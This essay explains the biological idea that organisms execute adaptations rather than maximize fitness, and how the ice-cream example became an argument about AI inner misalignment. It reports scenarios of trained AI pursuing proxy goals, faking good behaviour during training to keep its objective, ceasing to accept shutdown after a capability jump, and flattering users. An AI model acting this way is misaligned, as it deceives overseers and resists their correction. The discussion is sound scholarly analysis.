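# Adaptation-executers, not fitness-maximizers: taste buds, ice cream and the goals of trained AI

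## What does it mean to say that organisms execute adaptations?

An organism executes adaptations when its behaviour comes from mechanisms that natural selection built in its ancestors, whether or not those mechanisms still help it to leave descendants. On this view, people and other animals pursue food, warmth, sex and status rather than reproductive success itself, because ancestors who wanted those things left more descendants than those who did not. In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides (1992) wrote that "individual organisms are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers." In November 2007 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky built a short essay, *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, around that sentence, with the human taste for sugar and fat as its main example. The essay does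 not mention AI, but its example later became a standard argument that a trained AI may end up with goals other than the one its developers trained it on. The online essay *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* gives one version of this argument.

### Selection, fitness and adaptation

Natural selection happens whenever individuals in a population differ in some inherited feature and the difference affects how many descendants they leave. The variant that reproduces better makes up a larger share of each new generation and usually becomes standard throughout the species. Nobody directs the process, and it involves no foresight.

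Inclusive genetic fitness ("fitness" for short) is how well a gene variant or trait spreads, counting its carrier's own offspring and its effect on the offspring of relatives. Relatives count because they share recent ancestors with the carrier, which makes them more likely than strangers to have the same variant. A full sister has about a one-half chance of sharing a rare variant. Suppose the variant inclines its carrier to help her, and as a result the carrier has one fewer child and the sister raises three more. Weighted by one half, the sister's three extra children count as one and a half, which is more than the one child the carrier gave up, so the variant spreads even though its carrier has fewer children.

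Fitness in this sense is a property of designs more than of individual people. *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* (Symons, 1990), by the anthropologist Donald Symons, follows the biologist Alan Grafen in defining it as the average number of offspring that a given design of animal will produce, so we can't infer anything about the design from one person who happens to have eight children.

An adaptation is an inherited mechanism that became standard in a species because it helped ancestors reproduce. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, define it more strictly. The mechanism must recur from generation to generation, and its genetic basis must have spread through the species over evolutionary time. It must have spread because the mechanism dealt with a stable, recurring feature of the environment in a way that promoted reproduction better than rival designs did. A useful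 effect without this history is not an adaptation. For example, plants give off oxygen as a waste product of feeding themselves, and its benefit to people did not influence how that process evolved.

Whether something is an adaptation depends on the past, so counting people's children today can't settle it. Symons gives the example of fever. If fever helps the body fight infection, people with the highest fevers may still have fewer children than people with none, because they were ill in the first place. Likewise, the taste for sugar is an adaptation whether or not it increases anyone's fitness today.

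### From past selection to present behaviour

Tooby and Cosmides reach their claim by tracing the causes of behaviour. Selection acted on ancestral populations over many generations and left behind a set of mechanisms. An individual inherits the genes for these mechanisms at conception, and its behaviour then depends on the mechanisms and the input they receive from its surroundings. Selection cannot, in Tooby and Cosmides's phrase, directly "see" the individual in a particular situation and fit its behaviour to that situation; it can only change which mechanisms later generations inherit. So when behaviour serves fitness, it does so because the present resembles the past in the ways that matter to the mechanism. When the present differs in those ways, nothing in this process corrects the individual's behaviour towards fitness.

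Organisms that execute adaptations can still have goals, and some inherited mechanisms probably do work by seeking one, such as staying warm or protecting an infant. But Tooby and Cosmides deny that any inherited mechanism has maximum fitness as its goal, and they add that such a goal is probably impossible to build into any computational system. Symons agrees. Adapting a comparison made by his opponent Paul Turke, he says that a mind with only that rule would be like a chess program that consisted of the single instruction "win", which names the outcome but doesn't help to choose a move. This is a good reason to think that a goal of fitness would be useless on its own, but a weaker reason to think that no mind could have that goal on top of other machinery, as real chess programs have the goal of winning. The argument needs only that selection did not in fact give organisms such a goal.

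Tooby and Cosmides imagine two researchers watching a woman called Susan salt her eggs. The first thinks of people as fitness-maximizers, who choose whatever would most increase their fitness in their present situation, and asks how Susan is increasing her fitness by adding salt. The second asks which inherited mechanisms, if any, produce the human preference for salt, and how those mechanisms fitted the body's need for salt and the chances of finding it in the Pleistocene, the long epoch of hunting and gathering that ended about 12,000 years ago. Tooby and Cosmides recommend the second question. A researcher who asks the first has already assumed that an answer exists, and with enough determination will always find one, but a researcher who asks the second may find no such mechanism.

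The Israeli kibbutzim provide a more serious example. In these collective settlements, unrelated children grew up together in small groups from infancy, and as adults they took little sexual interest in one another. Tooby and Cosmides explain this by a mechanism, named after the anthropologist Edvard Westermarck, that dampens attraction between people who spent their first years in close company. Among foragers, such people were often siblings, so the mechanism reduced inbreeding. In the kibbutzim, growing up with unrelated children triggered the same mechanism, which led people to avoid suitable mates. This explanation holds whether the avoidance raises or lowers anyone's fitness. A researcher who assumed that people maximize fitness would have to look for a hidden benefit. Tooby and Cosmides show how easy it is to invent one by jokingly suggesting that strangers might make better mates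 because they are easier to deceive.

According to the 1990 paper, competent biologists ask the first researcher's question because they confuse the evolutionary process with the psychology it produced. Evolution involves feedback, in that designs that reproduce better become more common, and after long enough the result looks as if something had aimed at it. Some minds involve feedback too, as when a person feels cold, compares that with how warm they want to be and puts another log on the fire. This similarity tempts people to merge the two and mistake the "goal" of evolution for the organism's own goal. Tooby and Cosmides think the temptation is strong because people spend their lives explaining one another by wants and purposes. Even physicists will say that a muon, an unstable particle, "wants to decay", which is harmless unless someone takes it literally.

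### Ice cream, the screwdriver and the taste bud

Yudkowsky's essay is largely about distinguishing those two levels. It begins with taste buds, which fifty thousand years ago led people to sugar and fat, then the scarcest and most critical foods. In rich countries, calories are now so plentiful that they do harm, and bread lacks the micronutrients that leaves and nuts once supplied, but the taste buds are the same. A scoop of ice cream is a superstimulus, something that triggers an evolved response more strongly than anything in the ancestral environment did. It contains more sugar, fat and salt than any food a forager could have found. Yudkowsky writes that no one deliberately trying to maximize their fitness would eat a cookie unless they were starving. That is an exaggeration, since one cookie barely reduces fitness and sharing it might win a friend, but it is a fair description of a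 whole diet.

Symons had already used a grimmer example, smoking among the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa. They had recently acquired tobacco and cannabis, and about half the men and a third of the women smoked. The anthropologist Robert Bailey knew Efe who walked four and a half hours to a village, worked for two hours and walked back the same day for a supply that would last twelve hours. Heavy smokers gave up chances to earn food and goods, and among Efe men wealth was correlated with obtaining wives. Symons doesn't find this puzzling, because no one had reason to expect smoking to be adaptive. The smoking is a kind of natural experiment on what the human brain responds to. For the same reason, fast food may reveal more about how appetite works than hunter-gatherers' cooking does.

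Yudkowsky uses a screwdriver to show that a tool's purpose is in its designer's head and is not a property of the tool. A Phillips-head screwdriver will not reshape itself to fit a flat-head screw, although its designer meant it to turn screws. Once made, the tool exists independently of the designer. Yudkowsky distinguishes an object's cause, shape, consequence and meaning, which people confuse when they talk about what the object is for.

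The cause of a screwdriver is a designer who imagined it turning a screw. The actual turning came later, so it cannot have caused anything about the tool. The cause of a taste bud is a long line of ancestors who liked sugar, ate apples and had children, until everyone carried the variant (after 2,763 generations, in the essay's mock-precise figure). The shape is what the object physically is, such as a molecular sensor connected to the brain in the case of a taste bud, and it is the only one of the four found in the object itself. The consequence is whatever the object now brings about, which may be the reverse of what its history would suggest. A screwdriver can slip and cut a hand, and a taste for chocolate can lead to eating it, getting fat, having fewer dates and so having fewer children, though Yudkowsky offers this last example as an illustration, without data. The meaning depends on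 who is judging. A murderer may buy the screwdriver as a weapon, and a child may use it as a chisel. Yudkowsky likes the taste of chocolate, wishes it did less harm, and would happily redesign either the chocolate or his own biochemistry.

The comparison is imperfect because a screwdriver's purpose exists in its designer's mind. Organisms have no designer, as Symons points out, and fitness-maximizing is not part of their design either. Symons therefore objects even to calling maladaptive behaviour "off track", since such behaviour, unlike a hand with six fingers, need not depart from the design of the species.

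A taste bud is a sensor wired to reward circuitry, the brain systems that make an animal more likely to repeat what has just felt good. When sugar touches the sensor, the circuitry responds and the animal comes to want more food like it. People then use memory, planning and money to get that food. Selection therefore affects what they eat only indirectly. It shaped the sensor and the wiring, which shape the wants, which direct the behaviour. Every part of this system can work well and the outcome can still be bad for fitness, as may happen when someone skilfully plans a trip across town for better chocolate.

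People's wants formed under near-starvation, when food meant things like apples and roast rabbit, and people now act on those wants among cheap sweets and advertisements. Yudkowsky therefore rejects the summary that modern people do whatever would have spread their genes in a hunter-gatherer society. Nobody works out what would have been good for their ancestors' fitness, and hunter-gatherers had no chocolate, so they couldn't have had a policy on eating it.

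### The case for fitness-maximizing

Tooby, Cosmides and Symons were arguing against views that other researchers held. In 1988 the anthropologist Robin Dunbar wrote that the variety of social systems within a species follows from a single deep rule, such as "Maximize the number of offspring you rear to maturity", applied in different circumstances. Turke held that consciousness evolved to let people imagine scenarios and so cope with the new social conditions that culture keeps producing. If so, behaviour should still promote fitness in new conditions.

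The biologist Richard Alexander argued in *Epigenetic Rules and Darwinian Algorithms* (1990) that selection acts on mechanisms only through the behaviour they produce, and that in a species that lives in changeable conditions it will favour the ability to weigh costs and benefits over any fixed response. People copy those who succeed and avoid copying those who fail. They may consciously seek things that are several steps from reproduction. Reputation can bring power, power can bring wealth, and wealth can pay for raising children, while the person sincerely denies having any such aim. Alexander also thought that other people were the main environment in which the human mind evolved, and that this environment has changed less since the Pleistocene than many assume.

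His example was his father, a farmer who took up contour planting, grass waterways and black locust trees for fence posts before any of the neighbours did. He had the ideas from farming magazines and university circulars and picked the ones that looked likely to work on his land. There are no genes for grass waterways. There may well be genes for telling a promising innovation from a poor one, and Alexander thought it reasonable to predict that such choices would, on average, raise the reproduction of those who made them. (The locust trees were a mistake. Beetles got them a decade or so later.)

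Flexible learning is the opposing school's strongest point, and it does show that organisms are not just bundles of rigid routines. But the ability to learn is itself an inherited mechanism, so Tooby and Cosmides can count it among the adaptations that people execute. Alexander, who belongs to the opposing school, says that people adopt whichever alternative is reproductively most appropriate, but he adds that this necessarily means "in the environments of history". With that qualification, the two schools differ mostly over how general the mechanisms are and how much conditions have changed since the mechanisms evolved.

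Alexander's approach survives as human behavioural ecology, the study of how human behaviour varies with circumstances. Nettle, Gibson and colleagues (2013), in *Human Behavioral Ecology*, describe how its practitioners generate hypotheses by assuming that behaviour will be close to the optimum for fitness, while staying deliberately agnostic about mechanisms. Mace (2024), in *Why Do We Do What We Do?*, recounts one success: Nicholas Blurton Jones calculated that the best spacing of births for !Kung foragers in southern Africa was about four years, which matched the recorded median. This result doesn't favour behavioural ecology over evolutionary psychology, because foragers live in conditions closer to ancestral ones, where both schools expect behaviour to be near the optimum. Their expectations differ for modern societies. Brown and Richerson (2014), in *Applying evolutionary theory to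 human behaviour*, report that behavioural ecologists start from optimal behaviour and test for exceptions, while evolutionary psychologists stress the mismatch between old mechanisms and new surroundings. They also report that many younger researchers no longer identify with either camp.

### Why and how

A baby cries because she is hungry, because crying is innate, because all primates have some kind of distress call, and because crying gets her fed and so makes her more likely to survive. These four explanations can all be true at once. Mace uses the example to distinguish "proximate" explanations of how a behaviour comes about from "ultimate" explanations of why it evolved.

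In the comments under Yudkowsky's essay, one reader used this distinction to argue against Tooby and Cosmides. The reader argued that organisms maximize their expected fitness by executing adaptations. Maximizing fitness explains why they act as they do and executing adaptations explains how, so the two descriptions do not conflict. Similarly, Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, both executed instructions and picked the moves with the best prospects. On this view, an animal that acts against its fitness in strange surroundings has expectations that no longer match the world, which can happen to any maximizer.

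This is correct as a point about explanation, and Tooby and Cosmides's own chain includes selection as the reason the mechanisms exist. The difficulty is in predicting what an organism will do next. Other readers replied that Deep Blue rated positions by their value for winning, whereas animals do not rate their options by fitness. The phrase "maximizes expected fitness" is also ambiguous. If it applies to every evolved creature whatever the creature does, it applies even to a couple who decide never to have children, and so rules nothing out. If it means that creatures aim at fitness, that couple is a counterexample. The first reader answered that illness, error and unfamiliar surroundings produce exceptions to any such rule, and that most creatures do behave much as a fitness-seeker would. This is true in surroundings like those of their ancestors, but elsewhere the rule alone gives little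 idea of which exceptions to expect.

The defence depends on the word "expected". A maximizer with bad information should change its behaviour when it gets good information. But a person who reads the label on a tub of ice cream, and knows what the sugar will do, finds it just as sweet as before. According to *Adaptation Executors*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the forum that carries Yudkowsky's essay, if taste buds were trying to maximize fitness, people with too many calories and too few micronutrients would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful. Appetite can follow need, as it does in the many animals that seek out salt when they run short of it, but researchers have to study the mechanism to find out which needs it follows.

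## How did the taste-bud example become an argument about AI?

Yudkowsky's essay explained how selection can produce creatures that don't pursue what it selected for. AI training also keeps whatever scores well, so AI researchers asked whether a trained system might likewise end up with goals of its own. This was a carefully hedged possibility in 2019, but by 2025 Yudkowsky was presenting it as close to certain.

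### How training works

A model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, often billions, called parameters. They determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. They start out random, so the first outputs are useless. Developers choose an objective, which is a formula for scoring the outputs, and a training algorithm adjusts the parameters to improve the score. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026), a set of lecture notes for university students, gives the standard adjustment as Δθ = −ε ∂J/∂θ, where θ stands for the parameters, J for the cost (a measure of how bad the outputs are) and ε for a small step size. The derivative ∂J/∂θ is the rate at which the cost rises as a parameter increases, and the minus sign moves the parameter in the direction that lowers the cost. The algorithm, called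 gradient descent, repeats this step many times. It adjusts the parameters based only on how the outputs score, and nobody writes a goal into the model.

### Two optimizers and two objectives

The standard vocabulary for the problem comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They define an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective represented inside the system. A training algorithm is an optimizer because it searches through possible parameters. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because a person did the searching for a shape that would work. A network that classifies images usually isn't an optimizer either, since it runs no search of its own.

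Training could, however, produce a network that does search, for example by predicting the results of several plans and picking the best. There would then be two optimizers. The training algorithm is the base optimizer, and the criterion it uses to select among candidate systems is the base objective. The trained network is a mesa-optimizer (from a Greek word that Hubinger and colleagues gloss as "below"), and the goal it uses in its search is the mesa-objective. Inner misalignment is a mismatch between the two objectives. It differs from the outer alignment problem, which is a gap between the base objective and what the programmers wanted.

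They illustrate these terms with evolution:

| Term | In AI training | In evolution |
|---|---|---|
| Base optimizer | the training algorithm | natural selection |
| Base objective | the score that the algorithm improves | inclusive genetic fitness |
| Mesa-optimizer | a trained model that searches for good actions | a human brain |
| Mesa-objective | the goal that the model uses in its search | human desires, such as those for food and company |
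| Inner misalignment | the model's goal differs from the score | people decide not to have children |

Some tasks don't require a mesa-optimizer. Simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a system trained on it doesn't need to learn to search. Hubinger and colleagues expected search to be useful in varied environments, where no one could work out a good response to every situation in advance. They thought that AI systems in 2019 did not contain dangerous mesa-optimizers, and that researchers understood very little about when training would produce them.

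### The red doors

Suppose an agent learns to find its way through mazes. The base objective gives it 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. In every training maze, the doors happen to be red. An objective that gives 1 for reaching something red and 0 otherwise would produce the same scores, so the scores can't show which objective the agent has learned. The developers then move the agent to mazes where the doors are blue and some other objects are red.

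| What the agent reaches | Score for "reach a door" | Score for "reach something red" |
|---|---|---|
| A red door (training mazes) | 1 | 1 |
| A blue door (new mazes) | 1 | 0 |
| A red object that is not a door (new mazes) | 0 | 1 |

Over a hundred new mazes, an agent that reliably seeks doors scores 100 on the base objective. An agent that reliably seeks red things scores 0, although it had a perfect record in training. Unlike an agent that gets lost, it still finds its way through every maze, but it uses that skill to reach the wrong thing. Redness is its proxy, something that accompanied the selected outcome during training, as sweetness once accompanied nourishment, but can also occur without it.

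A few blue doors in training would have exposed this error. Hubinger and colleagues give a second example, in which the evidence is already present in training but doesn't help. Pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and the base objective depends only on the lamp. The delay before the reward shows that the reward depends on the light. But a system that wants to press buttons and a system that wants light will both press as often as they can, and an algorithm that selects on behaviour alone can't distinguish them.

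Hubinger and colleagues also offer a reason why selection might favour proxies. In a companion essay in the online collection Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky had asked why evolution did not make agents who care only about fitness, and who would eat because they had reasoned that food was necessary to reproduce. Such agents would give up candy as soon as it became harmful. Hubinger and colleagues answer that this reasoning would take a great deal of computation. A child who cared only about fitness could avoid stubbing its toe only by working out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. A child born disliking pain needs much less computation to avoid it, which leaves the brain free to plan. They suspect that complex training environments create similar pressure towards proxies, though they allow that a system might first become good at pursuing proxies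 and then move closer to the base objective later in training.

### From cravings to plans

The example changed meaning between 2007 and 2019. Yudkowsky wrote in 2007 that organisms run inherited mechanisms and do not maximize fitness. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues said something similar about most organisms, such as plants, which they described as following rules of thumb that evolution selected. But they said that humans do optimize, and that human brains search for ways to reach goals other than fitness.

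The difference matters because a craving for ice cream and a deliberate plan to get it are different failures. A person who means to lose weight but finishes the tub anyway has a mechanism that still responds to sugar as it always did. More intelligence might help this person, who might then think to keep no ice cream at home. A person who wants ice cream, finds out which shop is open and arranges a lift is using foresight to satisfy the taste, and more intelligence would make them better at it. An AI with the first kind of fault would make habitual errors, which developers could hope to notice and correct, whereas an AI with the second might find its way around obstacles, including the developers' corrections. Strictly speaking, only the second is inner misalignment, because only a system that searches has a mesa-objective.

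Hubinger and colleagues did not rely much on the comparison. In a footnote they write that evolution is more complicated than their account of it and that they do not expect the analogy to survive "intense scrutiny". They call it evocative and, "to some extent, an existence proof". An existence proof is a single example showing that something can happen. If humans are such an example, then selection can produce a planner with its own goals, but one example can't show how often this happens or whether gradient descent is likely to do it. For that, Hubinger and colleagues rely on arguments like those about the lamp and the toe.

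### The stronger claims of 2022

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone, Yudkowsky relied much more on human evolution. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, hosts the list. In the sixteenth item, he argues that training hard on an exact objective does not produce a system that keeps pursuing that objective in new surroundings. He cites humans as evidence, calling them "the only case we know about". He adds that there are deep theoretical reasons to expect the same again, because the first solutions that a limited search finds will do well on the objective without pursuing it.

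The fifteenth item is about timing. Yudkowsky treats the rise of modern humans as a process of about 50,000 years, with farming arriving about 40,000 years in. He says people did not stop serving fitness as soon as they began farming. They stopped later, when contraception and other technology arrived in a burst far too quick for selection to respond to, and many of the conditions that had kept human behaviour in line with fitness failed together. If AI follows this pattern, a long record of good behaviour will provide little reassurance, because the trouble comes after a jump in ability. Yudkowsky expects readers to object that gradient descent differs from natural selection. He replies that they are ignoring the only observed case in which a process of selection produced general intelligence.

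This uses the human case as much more than an existence proof. How much more it supports depends on how closely training resembles evolution and on the theoretical reasons. A later item gives the main theoretical reason, which is that training corrects a system's false beliefs because they make its predictions fail, but has nothing to correct when a system's goal agrees with the objective in every training case.

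Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, built a forecast on the same asymmetry in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He expects AI to take a "sharp left turn", a point where a system becomes very capable at tasks far from anything in its training. He expects its skills to carry over to those tasks and its good behaviour to break down. His "central analogy" is that apes ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, not for the sake of fitness, which they couldn't reason about. Humans can, but they still eat and have sex for the same reasons. They invented condoms, and would fight anyone who tried to take away their enjoyment of good food and told them to calculate fitness instead. Soares notes that clever people are eager to make their beliefs more accurate, but not to rewire their tastes to match what evolution selected for.

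Soares imagines a company called OpenMind that trains an AI in many games and simulations. The AI learns to accept being switched off, to answer questions about moral dilemmas correctly, and not to convince itself that bad situations are unlikely. The last lesson survives the sharp left turn because clear thinking is useful for almost any goal. The acceptance of shutdown does not survive, because a system that has been switched off can't pursue its goals. This gives a mechanism for the breakdown as well as a parallel with apes, but Soares says he is summarizing his view of the sharp left turn rather than arguing for it.

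### Ice cream in the 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Soares brought the argument to general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. They first explain why training would give an AI anything like wants. In a passage that the online *Book Review* quotes, they write that natural selection favoured ancestors who could hunt and find shelter, and "got creatures full of preferences as a side effect", because wanting is an effective way of getting things done. In the fourth chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For", they argue that the wants will be the wrong ones.

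Its main device, according to *IABIED Book Review*, is a story about two aliens who try to predict what humans will want once they have evolved. One expects humans to care only about fitness, so that they will eat only what nourishes them and have sex only to have children. The other expects them to have various drives that went along with fitness, and to go on valuing these for their own sake. The second alien is right, and humans go on to use contraception and eat sucralose, a sweetener with no calories. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) explains the parallel with AI. Developers can't directly give an AI a desire to help people, so they train it on outward signs, such as people's approval of its answers. An AI with more power might get those signs by drugging people. Or it might have acquired a stranger preference, and satisfy it with something as unlike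 human flourishing as sucralose is unlike sugar.

The book claims that an AI's goals will differ from the ones its developers intended, and that nobody can predict how they will differ. These two claims are easy to confuse. One sentence of the book makes both, describing the preferences of a mature AI as "practically impossible to predict" and "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own".

Contraception supports the first claim because it shows people pursuing a proxy at the expense of what evolution selected for. Ice cream is meant to support the second, but it shows only that the details are hard to predict. Someone who knew what early humans ate and needed might have guessed that their descendants' favourite treat would be raw bear fat with honey and salt, and probably wouldn't have thought of something frozen. But they could have correctly guessed that people would like food rich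 in sugar, fat and salt.

Neither claim implies the other. In the maze, anyone who noticed that all the training doors were red could predict exactly how the agent might go wrong. *IABIED Book Review* uses a lottery to explain how one can still argue from unpredictability to mismatch. Someone who can't predict the winning number can still be confident that their own ticket will lose. Likewise, if training could produce a huge range of goals and only a few of them are compatible with human survival, someone who can't predict which goal will emerge can still expect a bad one. This argument works only if training does not strongly favour the acceptable goals, just as a lottery draw does not favour any ticket.

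In the book's online supplement, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, Yudkowsky and Soares return to taste buds. They argue that our ancestors had to eat before they were smart. Selection could easily connect a sugar sensor to existing reward circuitry, whereas an instinct for healthy food would have needed genes for a concept of health. They compare our ancestors to squirrels, which hoard nuts without needing to understand winter. They say gradient descent also tends to pick up whatever most easily produces an immediate improvement in behaviour. They suggest this is why chatbots flatter their users, since training often rewarded flattery and gave them something like an instinct for it.

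They add that the training data does not separate "do what's genuinely helpful" from "do what makes the human say you're being helpful". This problem is similar to the red doors, but not quite the same. If users' approval was the training score, a model that seeks approval has learned the base objective exactly, and the gap is between that score and what the developers wanted. In the 2019 terminology, this is a failure of outer alignment. A model that kept flattering people after they began marking it down for flattery would be closer to the person with the ice cream.

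### The argument in steps

The example now appears in teaching material. Hanada, a physicist at Queen Mary University of London, explains mesa-optimizers in his notes and offers "ourselves" as a famous example, citing contraception and the taste for sweet food. His general point is that a model's own objective only has to agree with its training objective on the training data. He also describes a danger that Hubinger and colleagues had raised. A model that has its own objective and understands that it is in training could behave well for the time being, so that training does not change that objective. Hanada does not repeat their warning about intense scrutiny.

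Yudkowsky and Soares defend an argument with eight steps. The 2019 version omits the eighth step and uses "may" instead of "will probably" in the fifth and seventh.

1. Natural selection favoured fitness, and nothing else, over a very long time.
2. It produced humans, who plan and pursue goals, but whose goals are things that went together with fitness among their ancestors, such as sweet food and sex.
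3. When humans gained the power to change their surroundings, they used it to get those things in ways that do not serve fitness.
4. AI training resembles natural selection in the respect that matters, because it selects systems by how they behave in a limited range of situations and does not set their goals directly.
5. A trained AI that plans and pursues goals will therefore probably pursue proxies for its training objective.
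6. A sufficiently capable AI will have options that it never had in training, and some of them will serve the proxies at the expense of the objective.
7. Such an AI will therefore probably use its abilities to pursue something other than what its developers trained it for.
8. Nobody can predict what that will be, so developers cannot rule out a disastrous goal in advance.

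## Have people really departed from what evolution selected for?

Part of the argument concerns only people, so biologists can check it without studying AI. People supposedly want things that were correlated with fitness among their ancestors, and now get them in ways that do not increase it. Ice cream and contraception are the usual evidence. Contraception is much stronger evidence, because overeating seems to have very little effect on how many children people have.

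### Ice cream and bear fat

Yudkowsky's 2007 essay relied on the idea that ice cream contains more sugar, fat and salt than anything a forager could find. One reader objected that honey poured over animal fat easily beats ice cream. Ice cream is about 20% sugar and 10% fat. Honey is 82% sugar and animal fat is all fat, so an equal mix of the two is 41% sugar and 50% fat. Animal fat also contains slightly more salt than ice cream.

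"Point conceded," Yudkowsky replied. He then used the example to argue that preferences are hard to predict. People ended up preferring ice cream because of details, such as its being cold rather than melted, that nobody could easily have foreseen. The 2025 book makes the same point with bear fat mixed with honey and salt, which a well-informed alien would wrongly expect people to choose as a treat.

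In *I Ate Bear Fat to Prove a Point*, the blogger Alice Liu (2025) tested whether the alien was so wrong. Liu bought a jar of rendered bear fat (raw fat carries a risk of parasites), added honey and salt flakes, and served it on bread and crackers at a gathering of bloggers. About ten people came, and six rated both the snack and ice cream out of ten. Two preferred the bear fat, three preferred ice cream, and one gave both a ten. Both foods averaged 8.5.

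This is a weak test of human taste, because the tasters were volunteers who liked the idea and they compared a novelty in front of them with their memory of ice cream. Still, nobody scored the bear fat below seven, so the alien had a fair idea of what people enjoy. Liu thinks Yudkowsky's argument keeps some merit, because factories make ice cream rather than bear fat, and knowing people's tastes isn't enough to predict what they will usually eat.

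Readers disagreed about how hard that second step is. One argued that an alien who thought for five minutes would rule out bears, because nobody can farm them, and settle on a domesticated herbivore's cream. Cream is also easier to digest than pure fat. Freezing it would be harder to guess. Others replied that such reasoning is easy in hindsight. Yudkowsky suspected that some of his admirers were determined to prove him wrong, and asked why nobody was selling the snack if a third of tasters preferred it to ice cream.

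Another reader found a deeper problem. If people like bear fat more than ice cream, and mostly eat ice cream for practical reasons such as cows being easier to keep, then people with more power over their surroundings would switch to bear fat, as the alien forecast. The argument about AI depends on the opposite, a creature that becomes harder to predict as its options grow. The same reader expected that people who could engineer any food, or alter their own taste buds, would end up with something much stranger, which may be right, but a tasting session can't show it.

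### Behind the taste bud

Fat and carbohydrate seem to reach the brain's reward circuitry by separate routes, which may explain why people find the two together so hard to resist. DiFeliceantonio, Coppin and colleagues (2018) had people bid money for snacks in a brain scanner (*Supra-Additive Effects of Combining Fat and Carbohydrate on Food Reward*). Participants bid more for snacks that combined fat and carbohydrate than for snacks that were mostly one or the other, even though the snacks were matched for familiarity, liking and calories. Their reward circuitry also responded more strongly to the combination.

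In a study described in Medical Xpress' *Foods combining fats and carbohydrates more rewarding* (2018), 206 adults judged the calories in fatty foods accurately but those in carbohydrates badly. Dana Small, the study's senior author, suggests that the brain overestimates the energy in foods that combine the two. Foods rich in both are very rare in nature, apart from breast milk.

A later experiment supports this only in part. Perszyk, Hutelin and colleagues (2021), in *Fat and Carbohydrate Interact to Potentiate Food Reward in Healthy Weight*, asked 60 Americans to bid up to five dollars for each of 36 snacks of 120 calories each. If fat and carbohydrate reinforce each other, snacks that combine them should draw higher bids than snacks with either alone. The 30 participants of healthy weight bid more for the combination than for carbohydrate, but not reliably more than for fat (p = 0.29).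 The 30 heavier participants showed no significant preference among the three types. Results in rats fit the original finding better. In *Snack food intake in ad libitum fed rats*, rats ate as much of a mixture of fat and carbohydrate as they did of a snack food, but less of either nutrient alone.

The preference for fat depends at least as much on the gut as on the tongue. Li, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *Gut–brain circuits for fat preference*, gave mice a choice between artificially sweetened water and a fat emulsion. The mice preferred the sweetener at first, but by the second day they drank almost nothing but the fat. Mice that could not taste fat developed the same preference. Sensors in the intestine detect the fat, and the vagus nerve carries the signal to the brainstem. When the researchers silenced the brainstem cells that respond to fat, mice still found it attractive at the first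 lick but never came to prefer it to sweetener.

Sugar also acts through the gut. In *The preference for sugar over sweetener depends on a gut sensor cell*, Buchanan, Rupprecht and colleagues (2022) traced that preference to a single type of gut cell. Sucralose, the calorie-free sweetener in the 2025 book, is therefore a weaker example than it looks, because it tastes sweet but does not fully replace sugar in the gut.

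Researchers still disagree about how much learned food preferences depend on the vagus nerve. The review *Learning of food preferences* describes several experiments in which animals learned to prefer flavours paired with glucose even after surgeons had cut the nerve below the diaphragm. But in *The gut-brain vagal axis governs mesolimbic dopamine dynamics and reward events* (2026), mice with the nerve cut took to a drink of sugar and fat more slowly than intact mice, and drank less of it.

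Sung and Small (2025), in *In defense of pleasure*, go further and argue that unconscious signals from digestion are both necessary and sufficient to keep food rewarding, while conscious flavour is neither. They blame obesity on unhealthy diets that dull these signals rather than on the pleasure of eating. In trials where ultra-processed food led people to overeat, participants did not like it more than the alternative. However, much of the evidence that diet dulls these signals comes from animals.

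These findings improve Yudkowsky's example more than they damage it. The taste bud is a crude proxy for nourishment, but the system behind it checks whether energy has arrived and adjusts the animal's preferences to match. Ice cream passes that check because it supplies energy, but the check does not cover whether extra energy still helps the eater to have descendants.

### Does overeating cost people children?

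In Yudkowsky's example, eating chocolate leads to weight gain, then fewer dates, then fewer children. Norwegian data offer some support. *Associations between health behaviours, fertility and reproductive outcomes* reports that each extra point of body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) is associated with 0.004 fewer children for women and 0.006 fewer for men. If the relationship is linear, a hundred women with an index of 32 would have about four fewer children in total than a hundred women with an index of 22, and the difference for men would be about six. Heavier women also took longer to conceive, by about two and a half weeks for a ten-point difference in the index.

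These differences are small and are only correlations. The data also come from a study of parents, so they leave out people who never had children, the group in which a shortage of dates would do the most harm. The true harm could therefore be larger.

Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui (2022), in *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans*, calculated 33 polygenic scores for 409,629 people in Britain. Each score adds up many small genetic influences on a trait. Scores that predict better health, more education and higher earnings also predict fewer children. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui favour an economic explanation. People who can earn more can better afford a child, but they also give up more income by taking time to raise one, and the lost income can matter more. The pattern reverses among people who became parents later in life. If genes for good health go with smaller families,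 harm to someone's health is a poor guide to how much fitness they have lost. The ice cream example therefore shows that appetite can work against health, but it is only weak evidence that appetite works against fitness.

### Are small families a mistake?

Small families look like a clearer departure, but they could in principle increase fitness. Parents with two children can give more to each, and those two might leave more descendants than a larger number of children with less support would.

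Two studies tested whether parents who have fewer children and invest more in each end up with more descendants. Hillard Kaplan and colleagues (1995) interviewed about 7,000 men in Albuquerque, New Mexico, and found that the men with the most children also had the most grandchildren. Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson (2012) followed about 14,000 Swedes born between 1915 and 1929, and their descendants, across four generations. Swedes who had small families had richer and better-educated descendants, but fewer of them.

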